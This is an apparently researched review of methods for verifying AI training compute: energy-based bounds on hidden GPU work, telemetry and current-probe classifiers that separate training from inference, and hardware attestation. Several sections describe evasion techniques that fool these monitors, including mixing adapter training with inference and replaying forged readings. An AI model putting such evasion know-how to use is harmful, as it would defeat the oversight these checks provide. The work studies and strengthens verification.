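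Other measurements also show that the values being multiplied have a large effect on power. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that an A100's power varied by up to 67 percent when they changed only the values in a matrix multiplication. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, found changes of up to 38 percent on an A100 and similar trends on the older V100 and the newer H100. *TokenJoule*'s figures for ordinary operations and for padding differ by a factor of 1.9.

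The location of the data had little effect because multiplying large matrices uses each number many times. In this test, the chip used each number about 2,000 times after fetching it, so fetching made up only a small part of the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues expect a larger effect in programs limited by memory. Even when arithmetic dominates, moving data can take a noticeable share of the energy. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) attribute 17.9 percent of the energy of a large matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's newer B200 to data movement, which they reduced to 12.6 percent by reorganizing the work.

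A verifier who knows the number format can ignore the largest factor. For 16-bit numbers, the usual choice in AI training, the A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation. At these rates, 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, take between 1.10 × 10^14 and 2.19 × 10^14 joules, or about 31 to 61 gigawatt-hours (GWh) at the chip. These figures are for a chip running at full speed and include the power it draws when idle, so a run with many pauses would use more energy for the same number of operations.

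Suppose a verifier knows that a company's chips used 45 GWh on 16-bit operations. The chips may have performed anywhere from 0.74 × 10^26 to 1.47 × 10^26 operations, so the verifier can't tell whether the total passed the threshold. If the verifier doesn't know the number format either, the range widens to between 0.08 × 10^26 and 2.1 × 10^26.

Honest training would probably fall in a narrower range. The low end of 1.10 pJ comes from matrices of zeros, while random numbers resembling a real model's data use nearly as much energy as the most energy-intensive pattern. Liu and colleagues tested how well a single figure for energy per operation predicted the energy use of ordinary AI programs on the B200, using normally distributed random inputs. The error averaged 5.9 percent, with a maximum of 25 percent. A verifier could use such a figure if they trust the operator, but otherwise they have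 to allow for the whole range.

### Two limits on hidden work

Kimpson and colleagues measure hidden work as a share of the machine's capacity, which is the number of operations it could perform in the declared format at its peak rate over the whole observation. β is the largest share of hidden work that the meter reading can't rule out. The share used by declared work is its utilization, h.

The energy the chip uses sets one limit. The most that an honest run could use is

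declared operations × highest energy per operation + highest overhead

If the chip also does hidden work, it uses

declared operations × actual energy per operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + actual overhead

The verifier has grounds for suspicion only if the second amount exceeds the first. Hidden work has the most room when the actual energy per declared operation and the actual overhead are both at the low end of their ranges. Setting the two amounts equal then gives

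hidden operations = (declared operations × spread in energy per operation + spread in overhead energy) / energy per hidden operation

Dividing by the machine's capacity turns this into a share:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔP / (r_hidden × F)

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation, ΔP is the spread in overhead power, and F is the peak rate in the declared format. The energy limit rises with h because more declared work means more energy whose exact use the verifier can't determine.

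Time sets the other limit. Declared work takes up at least a share h of the observation, so at most 1 − h is left. If the hidden work uses a faster number format, the chip can fit more operations into that time. The capacity ratio γ is the peak rate in the hidden work's format divided by the peak rate in the declared format:

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two. Light declared work accounts for too little energy to conceal much, while heavy declared work leaves the chip little time for anything else.

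### The worst case of 1.16

The formula needs two more measured inputs. For the overhead, Kimpson and colleagues recorded the A100's power draw in five idle states, from a GPU that no program had opened to one that had just finished heavy work. The readings ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 W. To allow for error in the chip's sensor, the researchers lowered the minimum and raised the maximum by 5 percent each, which gave a spread of 41.2 W.

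The energy needed for hidden work was measured by adding increasing amounts of computation to a fixed ten-second window and recording how much energy use rose per added operation. This marginal energy is lower than the average energy per operation because a chip that is already switched on draws its overhead power anyway. Multiplying zeros in 8-bit format added the least energy, about 0.53 pJ per operation. The calculation uses 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the statistical margin.

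NVIDIA's published peak rates supply the rest. An A100 can perform 312 × 10^12 operations a second in 16-bit numbers and twice as many in 8-bit integers, so the capacity ratio is 2. For declared work in 16-bit numbers, the limits are

energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) = 2.14h + 0.26

capacity limit = 2 × (1 − h)

(In the overhead term, the 10^−12 in picojoules cancels the 10^12 in the peak rate.)

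| Utilization of declared work | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

The limits cross at a utilization of 42 percent, where β reaches its maximum of 1.16. At that utilization, the declared work is 131 trillion operations a second. The spread of 1.09 pJ in energy per operation leaves 143 W unexplained. Adding the 41 W spread in overhead makes 184 W, which is enough for about 360 trillion hidden operations a second at 0.51 pJ each. The remaining 58 percent of the time is just long enough to perform them in 8-bit integers.

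The share can exceed 1 because capacity is measured against the 16-bit peak, and the hidden operations run at twice that speed. If the hidden work also uses 16-bit numbers, its lowest marginal energy rises to 0.76 pJ, the capacity ratio falls to 1, and the worst case is 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider 16-bit hidden work a reasonable assumption for secret training of a frontier model, since they don't think 8-bit integers are workable for that.

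The worst case can arise with ordinary declared work, since β is at least 0.69 throughout the 20 to 60 percent utilization typical of language-model training. A power meter is much more informative when declared work keeps the chip almost fully occupied, but few real workloads do.

The figure of 1.16 is a deliberately pessimistic upper bound. It assumes that declared work, overhead and hidden work all use as little energy as possible in the same observation, which nobody has shown a single run can achieve. It also assumes that both kinds of work run at NVIDIA's published peak rates. At the rates the team's own programs reached, the worst case falls to 0.91. A matched-energy test on another A100 confirmed that at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity could go unnoticed, so the true worst case for this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is too large for a power meter to be the only check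 on a compute limit.

### Adding more checks

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far β would fall if the verifier had more information or could make stronger assumptions. Each row of this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added check | Condition | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| None | The declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| Re-running the declared work | The verifier knows the clock speed and data location, and its own hardware uses almost the same energy per operation | 0.34 |
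| Restricting the type of hidden work | Hidden operations cost at least 2.53 pJ each | 0.071 |
| Fixing the overhead | The GPU kept a program and its data loaded throughout | 0.059 |

If the verifier runs the declared work on its own chips, with the same data, it can measure the energy per operation instead of allowing for the full range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. The operator would have to let a trusted facility run its code and data, which may include trade secrets. Some uncertainty would remain because two chips never use exactly the same energy for the same work, and Kimpson and colleagues assumed a difference of 0.05 pJ per operation. With this measurement, the energy limit falls to 0.10h + 0.26 and the worst case to 0.34.

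Applying this to the 10^26 example reduces the unexplained energy due to energy use per operation from 30 GWh to 1.4 GWh. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that is still enough for almost 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold.

The assumed difference of 0.05 pJ may be too small. The team repeated its measurements on three more A100s of the same version and the results agreed to within 2 to 3 percent, but three cards is a small sample. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 90 percent of the GPUs in several large clusters and found that identical models differed in performance by 8 percent on average and by up to 22 percent. The study measured speed, not energy per operation, but it attributes the differences to manufacturing and power management, which affect both.

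Different versions of a chip are likely to vary more. Lee and colleagues fitted a power model to one version of the A100 and used it to predict another version's power, with an average error of 9.1 percent. The error was 6.7 percent when the model was transferred to the H100 and 12.7 percent when it was transferred to the L40S, which has a different kind of memory. Part of each error comes from the model itself, which was off by 8 percent even on the chip it was fitted to. If the verifier's hardware really differed by 9 percent, or 0.10 to 0.20 pJ, the worst case after re-running would be about 0.4 to 0.5.

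The largest relative improvement, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from an assumption about the hidden work rather than from the verifier's observations. The hidden operations that use the least energy multiply zeros and produce nothing of value, so Kimpson and colleagues measured more realistic work, using one layer of the trained language model Pythia-6.9B. They converted its main multiplications to 8-bit integers and ran it on data from real text. Each additional operation used 2.54 pJ in one configuration and 3.21 pJ in another. At 2.53 pJ, the lower end of the margin, the same unexplained energy is enough for only a fifth as many hidden operations.

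They present 0.071 as a case study and don't claim that all useful work uses as much energy per operation as the Pythia layer, which is probably a relatively inefficient example. In their other measurements, the A100 needed at most 2.19 pJ per operation for 16-bit matrix multiplication, even with the values that used the most energy. For 8-bit integers, it needed from 0.79 pJ to roughly 1.5 pJ, if the choice of values changes the energy by the usual factor of 1.88. If useful hidden work needed 1.5 pJ per operation, the worst case would be 0.12.

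Fixing the overhead narrows a range that includes a GPU on which no program has started, a state that a chip busy for the whole observation can't be in. Kimpson and colleagues dropped the readings taken before a program had loaded its data, which reduced the spread from 41.2 to 31.3 W and the worst case from 0.071 to 0.059. Overhead accounts for about 70 percent of what remains unexplained. A trusted sensor that measured the overhead directly would reduce the spread to about 8.5 W and the worst case to 0.030.

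Overhead power is small per chip but adds up over a large run. At 40 percent utilization, A100s need about 223 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. Over that time, a 41.2 W spread in overhead amounts to 9 GWh, more than six times the uncertainty from the 0.05 pJ difference per operation.

### Why the clock matters

Re-running the declared work is useful only if the verifier knows how fast the operator's chip was running, because a slower chip can use a lower voltage. Kimpson and colleagues assume a typical supply voltage of about 1 V that varies by 10 percent in either direction, so the energy per operation can differ by a factor of (1.1 / 0.9)², or about 1.5.

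Suppose the verifier re-runs the work at the highest voltage and measures 2.19 pJ per operation. If the operator's chip ran at the lowest voltage, it used only 1.46 pJ per operation for the same work. Even though the verifier knows the program and all the data, it must allow for this difference of 0.73 pJ, about two-thirds of the original range. Putting 0.73 pJ into the formula gives a worst case of 0.98, compared with 1.16 without re-running. The team's own figure is also about 1.

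The verifier could learn the clock speed if the chip reported it in a way the operator couldn't forge, if the facility had to run its chips at a fixed speed, or if an antenna picked up the clock's radio emissions. Kimpson and colleagues consider none of these ready for use. The figures of 0.34, 0.071 and 0.059 therefore describe what a future verifier might achieve.

They also couldn't measure the clock's effect themselves, because the computing centre didn't let them set the clock speed. In their energy-per-operation tests, the clock speed stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz. According to *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026), A100s offer 80 settings from 210 to 1,410 MHz, so the tests covered only the top 6 percent of the range.

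*Energy efficiency* (2024) found that lowering the GPU clock to 1,005 MHz on the Leonardo supercomputer cut the energy needed for the same fluid simulation by 24 percent, a factor of 1.3. A slower clock doesn't always save energy, because a longer run also uses more overhead energy. *GreenLLM* (2025) reports that language-model inference on an A100 used the least energy at an intermediate clock speed. Liu and colleagues found that on recent GPUs the voltage hardly changes at low clock speeds and rises steeply near the maximum. If the A100 behaves similarly, a modest reduction from the top speed would produce most of the saving.

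These results make a factor of 1.5 plausible, but it could be somewhat too high or too low for the A100. A wider range of clock speeds might also lower the energy needed for hidden work below 0.51 pJ, which would raise the bound. Kimpson and colleagues did not include changes in clock speed in their range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, so even the figure of 1.16 applies only to a chip running near its top speed.

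### From one A100 to a data centre

All the energy measurements come from A100s in one cluster with one version of NVIDIA's driver. The formula applies to any chip, but each chip model needs its own inputs. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026) lists peak rates for the B200 of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 4.5 × 10^15 with 8-bit, a ratio of 2, as on the A100. But chips of that generation can also use 4-bit numbers, at about four times the 16-bit rate. If every other input stayed the same, a capacity ratio of 4 would raise the worst case from 1.16 to 1.56.

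The assumption that secret training would use 16-bit numbers is also weaker on newer chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes software that trains language models partly in an 8-bit floating-point format, which the A100 doesn't support. Someone verifying B200s couldn't simply rule out 8-bit training and use the lower bound of 0.66.

Newer GPUs often run at their power limit, where the energy per operation affects their speed instead of their power. Liu and colleagues show that the time such a GPU needs for a task is roughly the task's energy divided by the power limit. A B200 held at 1,000 W can therefore perform more or fewer operations per second at the same power reading. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* reports a possible example, in which one kind of matrix multiplication on a B300 took 39 percent less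 time with all-zero weights than with random ones. The test didn't record power or clock speed, so the cause is uncertain.

Kimpson and colleagues also had no external meter. They used the energy counter inside the GPU, for which NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure, and assumed an error of up to 5 percent. A meter on the supply line would have its own calibration error and would also measure losses in the power supply and some of the power used for cooling. Another 20 W of uncertainty in the overhead would raise the lowest bound from 0.059 to 0.084.

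The formula also applies only to a single chip, and multiplying β by the number of chips would be misleading. Ten A100s that are each 40 percent busy could hide work equal to the capacity of 11 chips. If the same declared work filled four of them and left six idle, they could hide only about 1.6 chips' worth. The total therefore depends on how the operator divides the declared work among the chips, which the verifier may not know. Shared cooling and power supplies complicate the sum further.

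The formula also uses only the total energy of an observation, not how power rises and falls within it. If energy per operation and overhead could change freely from moment to moment, this pattern would add no information about the number of operations. But real chips can change their power only so quickly, and an operator may have to declare a schedule in advance, so Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier could learn more from the full recording than from its total. They didn't test this, and they left open whether the pattern shows what kind of work a chip is doing, which laboratory studies have examined separately.

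## Laboratory tests of telling training from other work

Training and inference can use the same amount of energy, but their power and activity readings may still rise and fall differently. To test whether a monitor could rely on these differences, researchers have recorded many programs, labelled each recording, and trained classifiers to identify the training runs. Earlier studies identified programs on supercomputers in a similar way, but the newer work also includes attempts to fool the classifier.

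### A classifier for telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, and read the nine NVML signals once a second. Of these runs, 867 were training. Training was undisguised in 446 runs, which included small image classifiers and language models of up to 70 billion weights spread over several GPUs. The other 421 were attempts to disguise training as something else. Another 352 runs were inference, mostly by language models, and the remaining 185 were other work, such as physics simulation, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idling.

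A simple rule about load would not have been enough to separate training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari calculated the number of operations per byte fetched from memory for 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of these (35 percent), the ratio was in the range typical of training. Prefill by small language models matched training almost exactly.

The classifier therefore also uses the way the readings change. Rahman and Tajdari cut each recording into 30-second windows, with a new one starting every 15 seconds, and described each window with 166 features. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics, 13 for each signal, such as the average, the range, and the standard deviation divided by the average. Another 15 are autocorrelations, which measure how closely a signal matches a delayed copy of itself:

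autocorrelation at delay k = Σ(xₜ − m)(xₜ₊ₖ − m) / Σ(xₜ − m)²

Here xₜ is the reading at second t and m is the average over the window. Suppose the power alternates between five seconds high and five seconds low. The autocorrelation is strongly negative at a delay of five seconds, because every high reading lines up with a low one, and strongly positive at ten seconds, because high readings line up with high ones. Irregular customer traffic would give values closer to zero at both delays. Other features include the share of time the GPU is idle and how long its memory use takes to level off after a job starts.

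A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies each window. For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari recommend two forests in sequence, the first to separate AI from other work and the second to separate training from inference. They withhold the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed from the second forest so it can't learn to identify training by a particular chip's wattage.

The classifier correctly labelled 98.2 percent of windows from runs outside its training data, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent. Logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, reached 89.8 percent. The difference suggests that many features are informative only in combination with others.

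The classifier also transferred well to unfamiliar hardware. Rahman and Tajdari tested it on each of nine GPU models in turn after training it on the other eight. It was 100 percent accurate for eight of the nine and at least 99.4 percent accurate for the B200. When they trained it on a single model, accuracy stayed above 90 percent if they trained it on one data-centre GPU and tested it on another, but often fell below 50 percent if they trained it on a consumer card and tested it on a data-centre GPU. The nearly perfect scores are probably partly because many of the same programs ran on several GPU models, so the classifier had already seen them on other chips. In a test on unfamiliar programs, a version trained on data without any evasion was 97.6 percent accurate on average.

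These recordings differ from real operations. They total about 65 hours, and the average run lasted less than three minutes. Start-up, when a program loads its data and claims memory, takes up a much larger share of such a short run than of one that lasts for months. The data also don't include inference servers with many simultaneous users, which AI companies use to serve most of their customers. The published lists of workloads don't include reinforcement learning either.

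### False alarms among 10,000 GPUs

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 GPUs a verifier monitors are secretly training a model. In each window, the classifier raises about 10 true alarms and 306 false ones, so roughly 3 percent of its alarms are correct.

The verifier could require several flags before acting. This works very well if the classifier's mistakes are independent from one window to the next. Suppose an alarm requires flags in at least five out of ten consecutive windows, which take five minutes if they don't overlap. A GPU that wasn't training would meet this condition in about six out of a million ten-window periods, so the whole fleet would produce one false alarm every hour and a half. A GPU that was training without disguising it would almost always trigger an alarm.

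But the mistakes may instead come from particular programs that always look like training. In that case, the same 306 GPUs would be flagged in every window, so waiting would not help. A verifier would have to investigate those programs and add them to the classifier's training data. The results for different window lengths suggest this explanation. If mistakes were mostly random noise, accuracy should improve with longer windows, which average more readings. Rahman and Tajdari found that it stayed between 98.2 and 99.0 percent for every length from 15 seconds to two minutes, and it was already 98.15 percent at five seconds.

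### Five rounds of evasion

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier against 20 families of evasion over five rounds. In each round, they designed new ways to disguise training, tried them on the existing classifier, and then retrained it with examples of those disguises, a process called hardening. The hardened classifier detected every disguise it had been trained on. To estimate how well it would detect new disguises, they retrained it with each family left out in turn and tested it on that family.

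| Round | General type of evasion | Detection before hardening | Detection after hardening, family unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combinations on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguises spread over several GPUs | 71–100% | at least 99.6% |
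| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The average detection rate for unseen families was 95.2 percent without the last round and 92.2 percent with it. These averages weight every family equally, as if an evader chose one at random. An evader who could find out which family worked best would use it, so the lowest rates matter more. The lowest detection rate without knowledge of the classifier was 59 percent, and five of the 20 families had rates below 90 percent.

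In the last round, the evader could examine the previous classifier for weaknesses. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. Because they have released their own classifier for others to try to defeat, a regulator would need to train a separate one and keep it secret. The lowest rate, 43 percent, was for a disguise that mixed inference with the training of an adapter, a small set of additional weights that modifies an existing model. Training an adapter takes little compute and can change a model's behaviour, but it can't produce a frontier model from scratch. The weakness therefore matters more for a ban on all training than for a limit on very large runs.

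The results for several GPUs are the most encouraging for a verifier, since no frontier model can be trained on a single GPU. Rahman and Tajdari attribute them partly to traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. This is doubtful because none of the nine signals measures NVLink traffic. The classifier could have detected it only indirectly, for example through changes in power while the GPUs waited for data. The four multi-GPU families were also closely related, so when one was left out of the training data, the data still contained similar disguises. The largest machine had eight GPUs, and it is unclear how the results apply to thousands.

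Some disguises also raised power use outside the GPU. In 49 runs on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's power readings with those from a smart plug. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 W during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 W during several types of evasion, because the disguise kept the CPU busy. A monitor that reads only the GPU would miss this. An extra 100 W is easy to notice on a desktop, but much harder to notice on an eight-GPU server that draws 8 kW and whose CPUs may be busy with other work.

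### Energy per token

Rahman and Tajdari argue that evasion has a physical limit. Because of the backward pass, training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as running inference on them. An evader can spread this energy over time or train less, but can't train the same model on the same tokens using only as much energy as inference would. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more important to detection as evaders learn to disguise other signals.

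Training generally uses more energy per token than inference when the inference consists of forward passes like those in training. But a monitor measures the GPU's energy use, not the number of tokens it processed. If, hypothetically, inference took 1 J per token and training took 3 J, a GPU that used 300 J could have served 300 tokens or trained on 100. The token count would distinguish the two, but it normally comes from the operator.

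Inference also has no fixed energy per token. In the *LLM-PowerTrace* recordings, it fell at least 17-fold as a server became busier, much more than the threefold difference the argument depends on. An operator could report a plausible number of tokens for a quiet server and use the rest of the energy for training.

Average power is no more reliable, since either kind of work can keep a GPU fully busy. Rahman and Tajdari added cumulative energy to their features in the third round, but over a 30-second window this is just average power, which the classifier already had, multiplied by 30 seconds.

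A GPU's energy use limits how much hidden training it could have done. If training takes at least 3 J per token, a GPU that used 300 J can't have trained on more than 100 tokens. To detect whether it trained at all, the monitor still has to rely on the pattern of the readings, which an evader can change.

### Readings the operator can forge

These results all assume that the readings are genuine. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud provider, which reads NVML from the host computer and could use such a classifier with existing hardware. In April 2026, Ansari rated workload classification as ready for cooperative settings but noted that nobody had systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later.

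An outside verifier gets the readings through the operator's software, which could return invented numbers or, during training, replay readings recorded during earlier inference. Even a perfect classifier would label the replayed readings as inference, so improving the classifier would not prevent this deception.

Rahman and Tajdari propose three protections. First, the monitor must read the sensors through a part of the chip that the operator's software can't alter. Second, the chip must sign each message with a secret key stored in its hardware, so that nobody can change the numbers on the way to the verifier. The signed message must also include a random number the verifier has just sent, so that the operator can't replay an old message. Third, the machine must check that the monitoring program is the approved version before running it, or the operator could substitute one that labels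 all work as inference. Each protection depends on the others, since a reading can be false before the chip signs it.

The H100 already has some of the necessary parts. According to Ansari, NVIDIA builds secret keys into the chip during manufacture, the chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature before it starts, and it can issue a signed report on its own state. Ansari considers building on this commercial equipment a near-term engineering task. A version that could withstand a government with physical access to the chips still needs research and development.

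Protected counting of operations, which is closely related to protected sensor readings, is further from being ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Secure enclaves, areas of a chip that isolate a program from the rest of the machine, also need more work before a regulator could depend on them. When Ansari wrote, NVIDIA's version did not support workloads that ran on several GPUs, although the company had indicated that a later generation would.

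Enclaves have a poor security record. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) lists successful attacks on Intel's and AMD's designs and a low-cost attack that also affects NVIDIA's. It also notes that NVIDIA explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its enclave is meant to resist. An operator who owns the building has plenty of time and privacy for such an attack. Ansari argues that no hardware can prevent all tampering, so the realistic goal is hardware that shows when somebody has tampered with it, as nuclear inspectors' seals do.

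### Timing puzzles and program counters

Monfared and colleagues tried to avoid trusting either the GPU or its host computer to report how busy the GPU is. Their verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and measures how long the answer takes. The answer takes longer if other work is using the same parts of the chip. Each puzzle contains a new random number, so the operator can't prepare the answer in advance.

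Researchers tested three kinds of puzzle that keep the arithmetic units busy. The first requires many guesses at once, the second requires a long chain of steps that can't be done in parallel, and the third requires large matrix multiplications on the tensor cores. The puzzles generally took longer to solve when language models ran on the same GPU, and larger models tended to cause more delay. But the puzzles have to run continuously, so they use extra power and noticeably slow the legitimate work.

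A fourth test checks whether the GPU's memory is free for the verifier's data. The verifier fills most of the memory with random data, and then, at unpredictable moments, requests a calculation that needs to read from all over it. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link:

extra time ≈ amount of data moved / speed of the link

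In an invented example, fetching 20 gigabytes over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second adds 0.4 seconds. Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory and found a timing difference of more than 350 milliseconds between data in the GPU's memory and data in the host's, which was easy to detect even over a network. A language model with 72 billion weights didn't fit beside the test data and caused a visible delay. The test runs only occasionally and barely slows other work, but most of the GPU's memory is unavailable while the test is in force.

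None of these tests separates training from inference. The language models in the experiments ran inference, and training would delay the answers for the same reasons. The memory test would be more useful for confirming that a GPU declared idle has no room for a large model. It wouldn't help with a GPU that legitimately serves a large model, since that model needs the memory. The puzzles also can't distinguish between two GPUs of the same model, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the GPU under inspection produced it. Monfared and colleagues did not set alarm thresholds or calculate detection and false-alarm rates.

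Activity counters could provide more detail, if someone can read them reliably and quickly enough. In *Wave*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) use them to check the size of a model during inference. A customer might want to know that a cloud provider hasn't substituted a smaller model, and a regulator that a model isn't larger than allowed. A model's width and number of layers determine how many operations it performs and how many bytes it loads, so the software looks for dimensions that fit both the counters and the claimed size. If none fit, the claim is false. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, tests this with claimed sizes 25 percent below and above the true one, on two consumer cards and the H100.

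The overhead comes from the profiler, Nsight Compute. It inserts its own code into the program being measured, as NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* explains, and can collect readings each time the program starts a kernel, a small routine that runs on the GPU. A language model starts kernels constantly. With the overhead Rahman and Tajdari report for Wave, a one-minute job takes 13 to 54 minutes. Spot checks are still possible, and the published tests need only two generated tokens. But the profiler works inside the operator's software, so a verifier would still need protection against forged counts.

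### A classifier for the current supplied to a GPU

A sensor that belongs to the verifier avoids the forgery problem, provided the operator can't interfere with it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski probe around the supply cable of an H200, a data-centre GPU similar to the H100 but with more memory. The probe is a coil that surrounds the wires without touching the metal. A changing current produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the coil:

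voltage = M × rate of change of current

M is a constant that depends on the coil. Electronics in the probe use the voltage induced in the coil to reconstruct the current's fluctuations. A steady current induces no voltage, so the probe can't measure average power. It responds to fluctuations that repeat between 34 and 30 million times a second.

A training step may last a second or more, which is too slow for the probe to measure directly. The steps still appear as changes in the strength of faster fluctuations, which are stronger when the GPU is busy than when it is waiting. Gargiulo and Kulp measure this strength over 2-millisecond intervals and call the resulting curve the envelope.

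The test used 930 five-second recordings, with 10 million readings a second. Seventeen language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, each ran inference and three forms of training: updating all the weights, training an adapter, and combining the gradients of several small batches before each update. Ten recordings of each model on each of these four tasks made up 680 of the total. The other 250 came from 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including sorting, copying data and leaving the GPU idle.

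Two random forests in sequence, one to detect AI and one to detect training, classified each recording from 30 features. Most of these describe how the signal is distributed across frequencies, and none depends on its overall strength. The classifier was 97 percent accurate on language models outside its training data, compared with 55 percent for always answering "training".

Very fast readings were unnecessary. Almost all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still 95 percent after the researchers cut the sampling rate 256-fold, to 38,000 readings a second. That is slightly below the rate used for compact discs, so a verifier could use much cheaper recording equipment.

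The most recognizable part of training is the optimizer update, which inference lacks. During the update, the GPU waits for memory, and its current becomes quieter and changes in frequency for a few tens of milliseconds. Telemetry read once a second would usually miss this.

Gargiulo and Kulp designed their test so that every five-second training recording contained at least one complete update. In a large run, each step may take longer than five seconds. If an update occurred once every 20 seconds, only about a quarter of the recordings would include one, and the classifier would have to recognize the rest from the forward and backward passes. A verifier that recorded continuously would eventually capture an update, but Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test this.

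The inference recordings were also unusual in that they contained only forward passes over complete batches of text, similar to prefill. The batch sizes were the same as in training, which made the comparison harder in one respect because batch size couldn't be used to tell the two apart. But the recordings included no decode, which makes up much of the work in serving a language model.

### Evasion against the current classifier

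Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four types of evasion on all 17 language models, making 680 more recordings. The next table gives the detection rates for three versions of the classifier. One was trained on no examples of evasion, one on every type except the one being tested, and one on every type but not on the language model being tested. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. The last column shows how much training speed the operator lost compared with openly updating all the weights, for the four models for which the researchers report it.

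| General type of evasion | No evasion seen | Type unseen | Language model unseen | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing training down | 74–92% | 100% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing adapter training with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% | 34–69% |

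As with telemetry, adapter training mixed with inference was the hardest to detect. The update took up only about 1 percent of the recording, too little to have much effect on features calculated over all five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the update itself. It measures the deepest dip in the envelope:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average / median)

If the envelope has a median of 100 and its lowest 20-millisecond average is 32, the depth is 0.68, which is about typical for these disguised runs. An idle moment can also produce a deep dip, so the rule changes the label from inference to training only if the dip is deep and its frequencies match those of an update. With this rule, detection of the hardest type rose to between 98 and 100 percent for the classifier that had not been trained on it.

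That result overstates how well the method would work against an unfamiliar disguise. The researchers wrote the rule after finding that the classifier missed this type of evasion, and nobody tried to evade the rule itself. They also set its threshold so that it produced no extra false alarms on the recordings they had. When they set the threshold on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule added 0.6 percentage points to the false-alarm rate for one version of the classifier and 2.5 for another. Across the 9,990 innocent GPUs in the earlier example, 2.5 points would add about 250 false alarms in every window.

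The rule may also work less well on large training runs, because they often divide the weight updates among GPUs, which shortens the dip. By a rough estimate, a common type of optimizer moves about 30 bytes for each weight it updates. An H200 can move 4.8 × 10^12 bytes a second, so it needs about 60 milliseconds to update 10 billion weights. If 10,000 GPUs share a model with a trillion weights, each updates 100 million of them in less than a millisecond, and the dip would hardly show in a 20-millisecond average. The GPUs may also be less active while they exchange gradients, which could provide another signal, but all of Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings come from a single GPU, so they can't show this.

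The loss of speed is a deterrent. A training run that should take 30 days would take 42 days with a loss of 28 percent and 98 days with a loss of 69 percent. These figures understate the slowdown for adapter training, because they are relative to updating all the weights, which is normally much slower. However, an operator with paying customers could recover some of the cost by using the inference in the mixture to serve them. Rahman and Tajdari consider this kind of evasion uneconomic at the scale of a frontier model, but they don't calculate the cost.

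Reinforcement learning also normally mixes inference with occasional updates, so a classifier that can't detect this mixture might miss a reinforcement-learning run even if nobody had tried to disguise it.

For the hardest type, the current classifier detected 48 to 88 percent of cases and the telemetry classifier detected 43 percent, but these rates are not directly comparable because only the evader in the telemetry study could examine the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that faster readings make evasion more difficult, which is plausible, but this comparison does not establish it. They also misreport Rahman and Tajdari's average for unseen evasions, which is 92.2 percent. The 98.2 percent they give is the accuracy over the whole collection.

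Unlike telemetry, current probes require the verifier to have access to the building, install a probe at each GPU it wants to monitor, and prevent the operator from tampering with the probes, probably by keeping inspectors on site. A meter for the whole building would need far less equipment, but it would combine the signals of all the GPUs.

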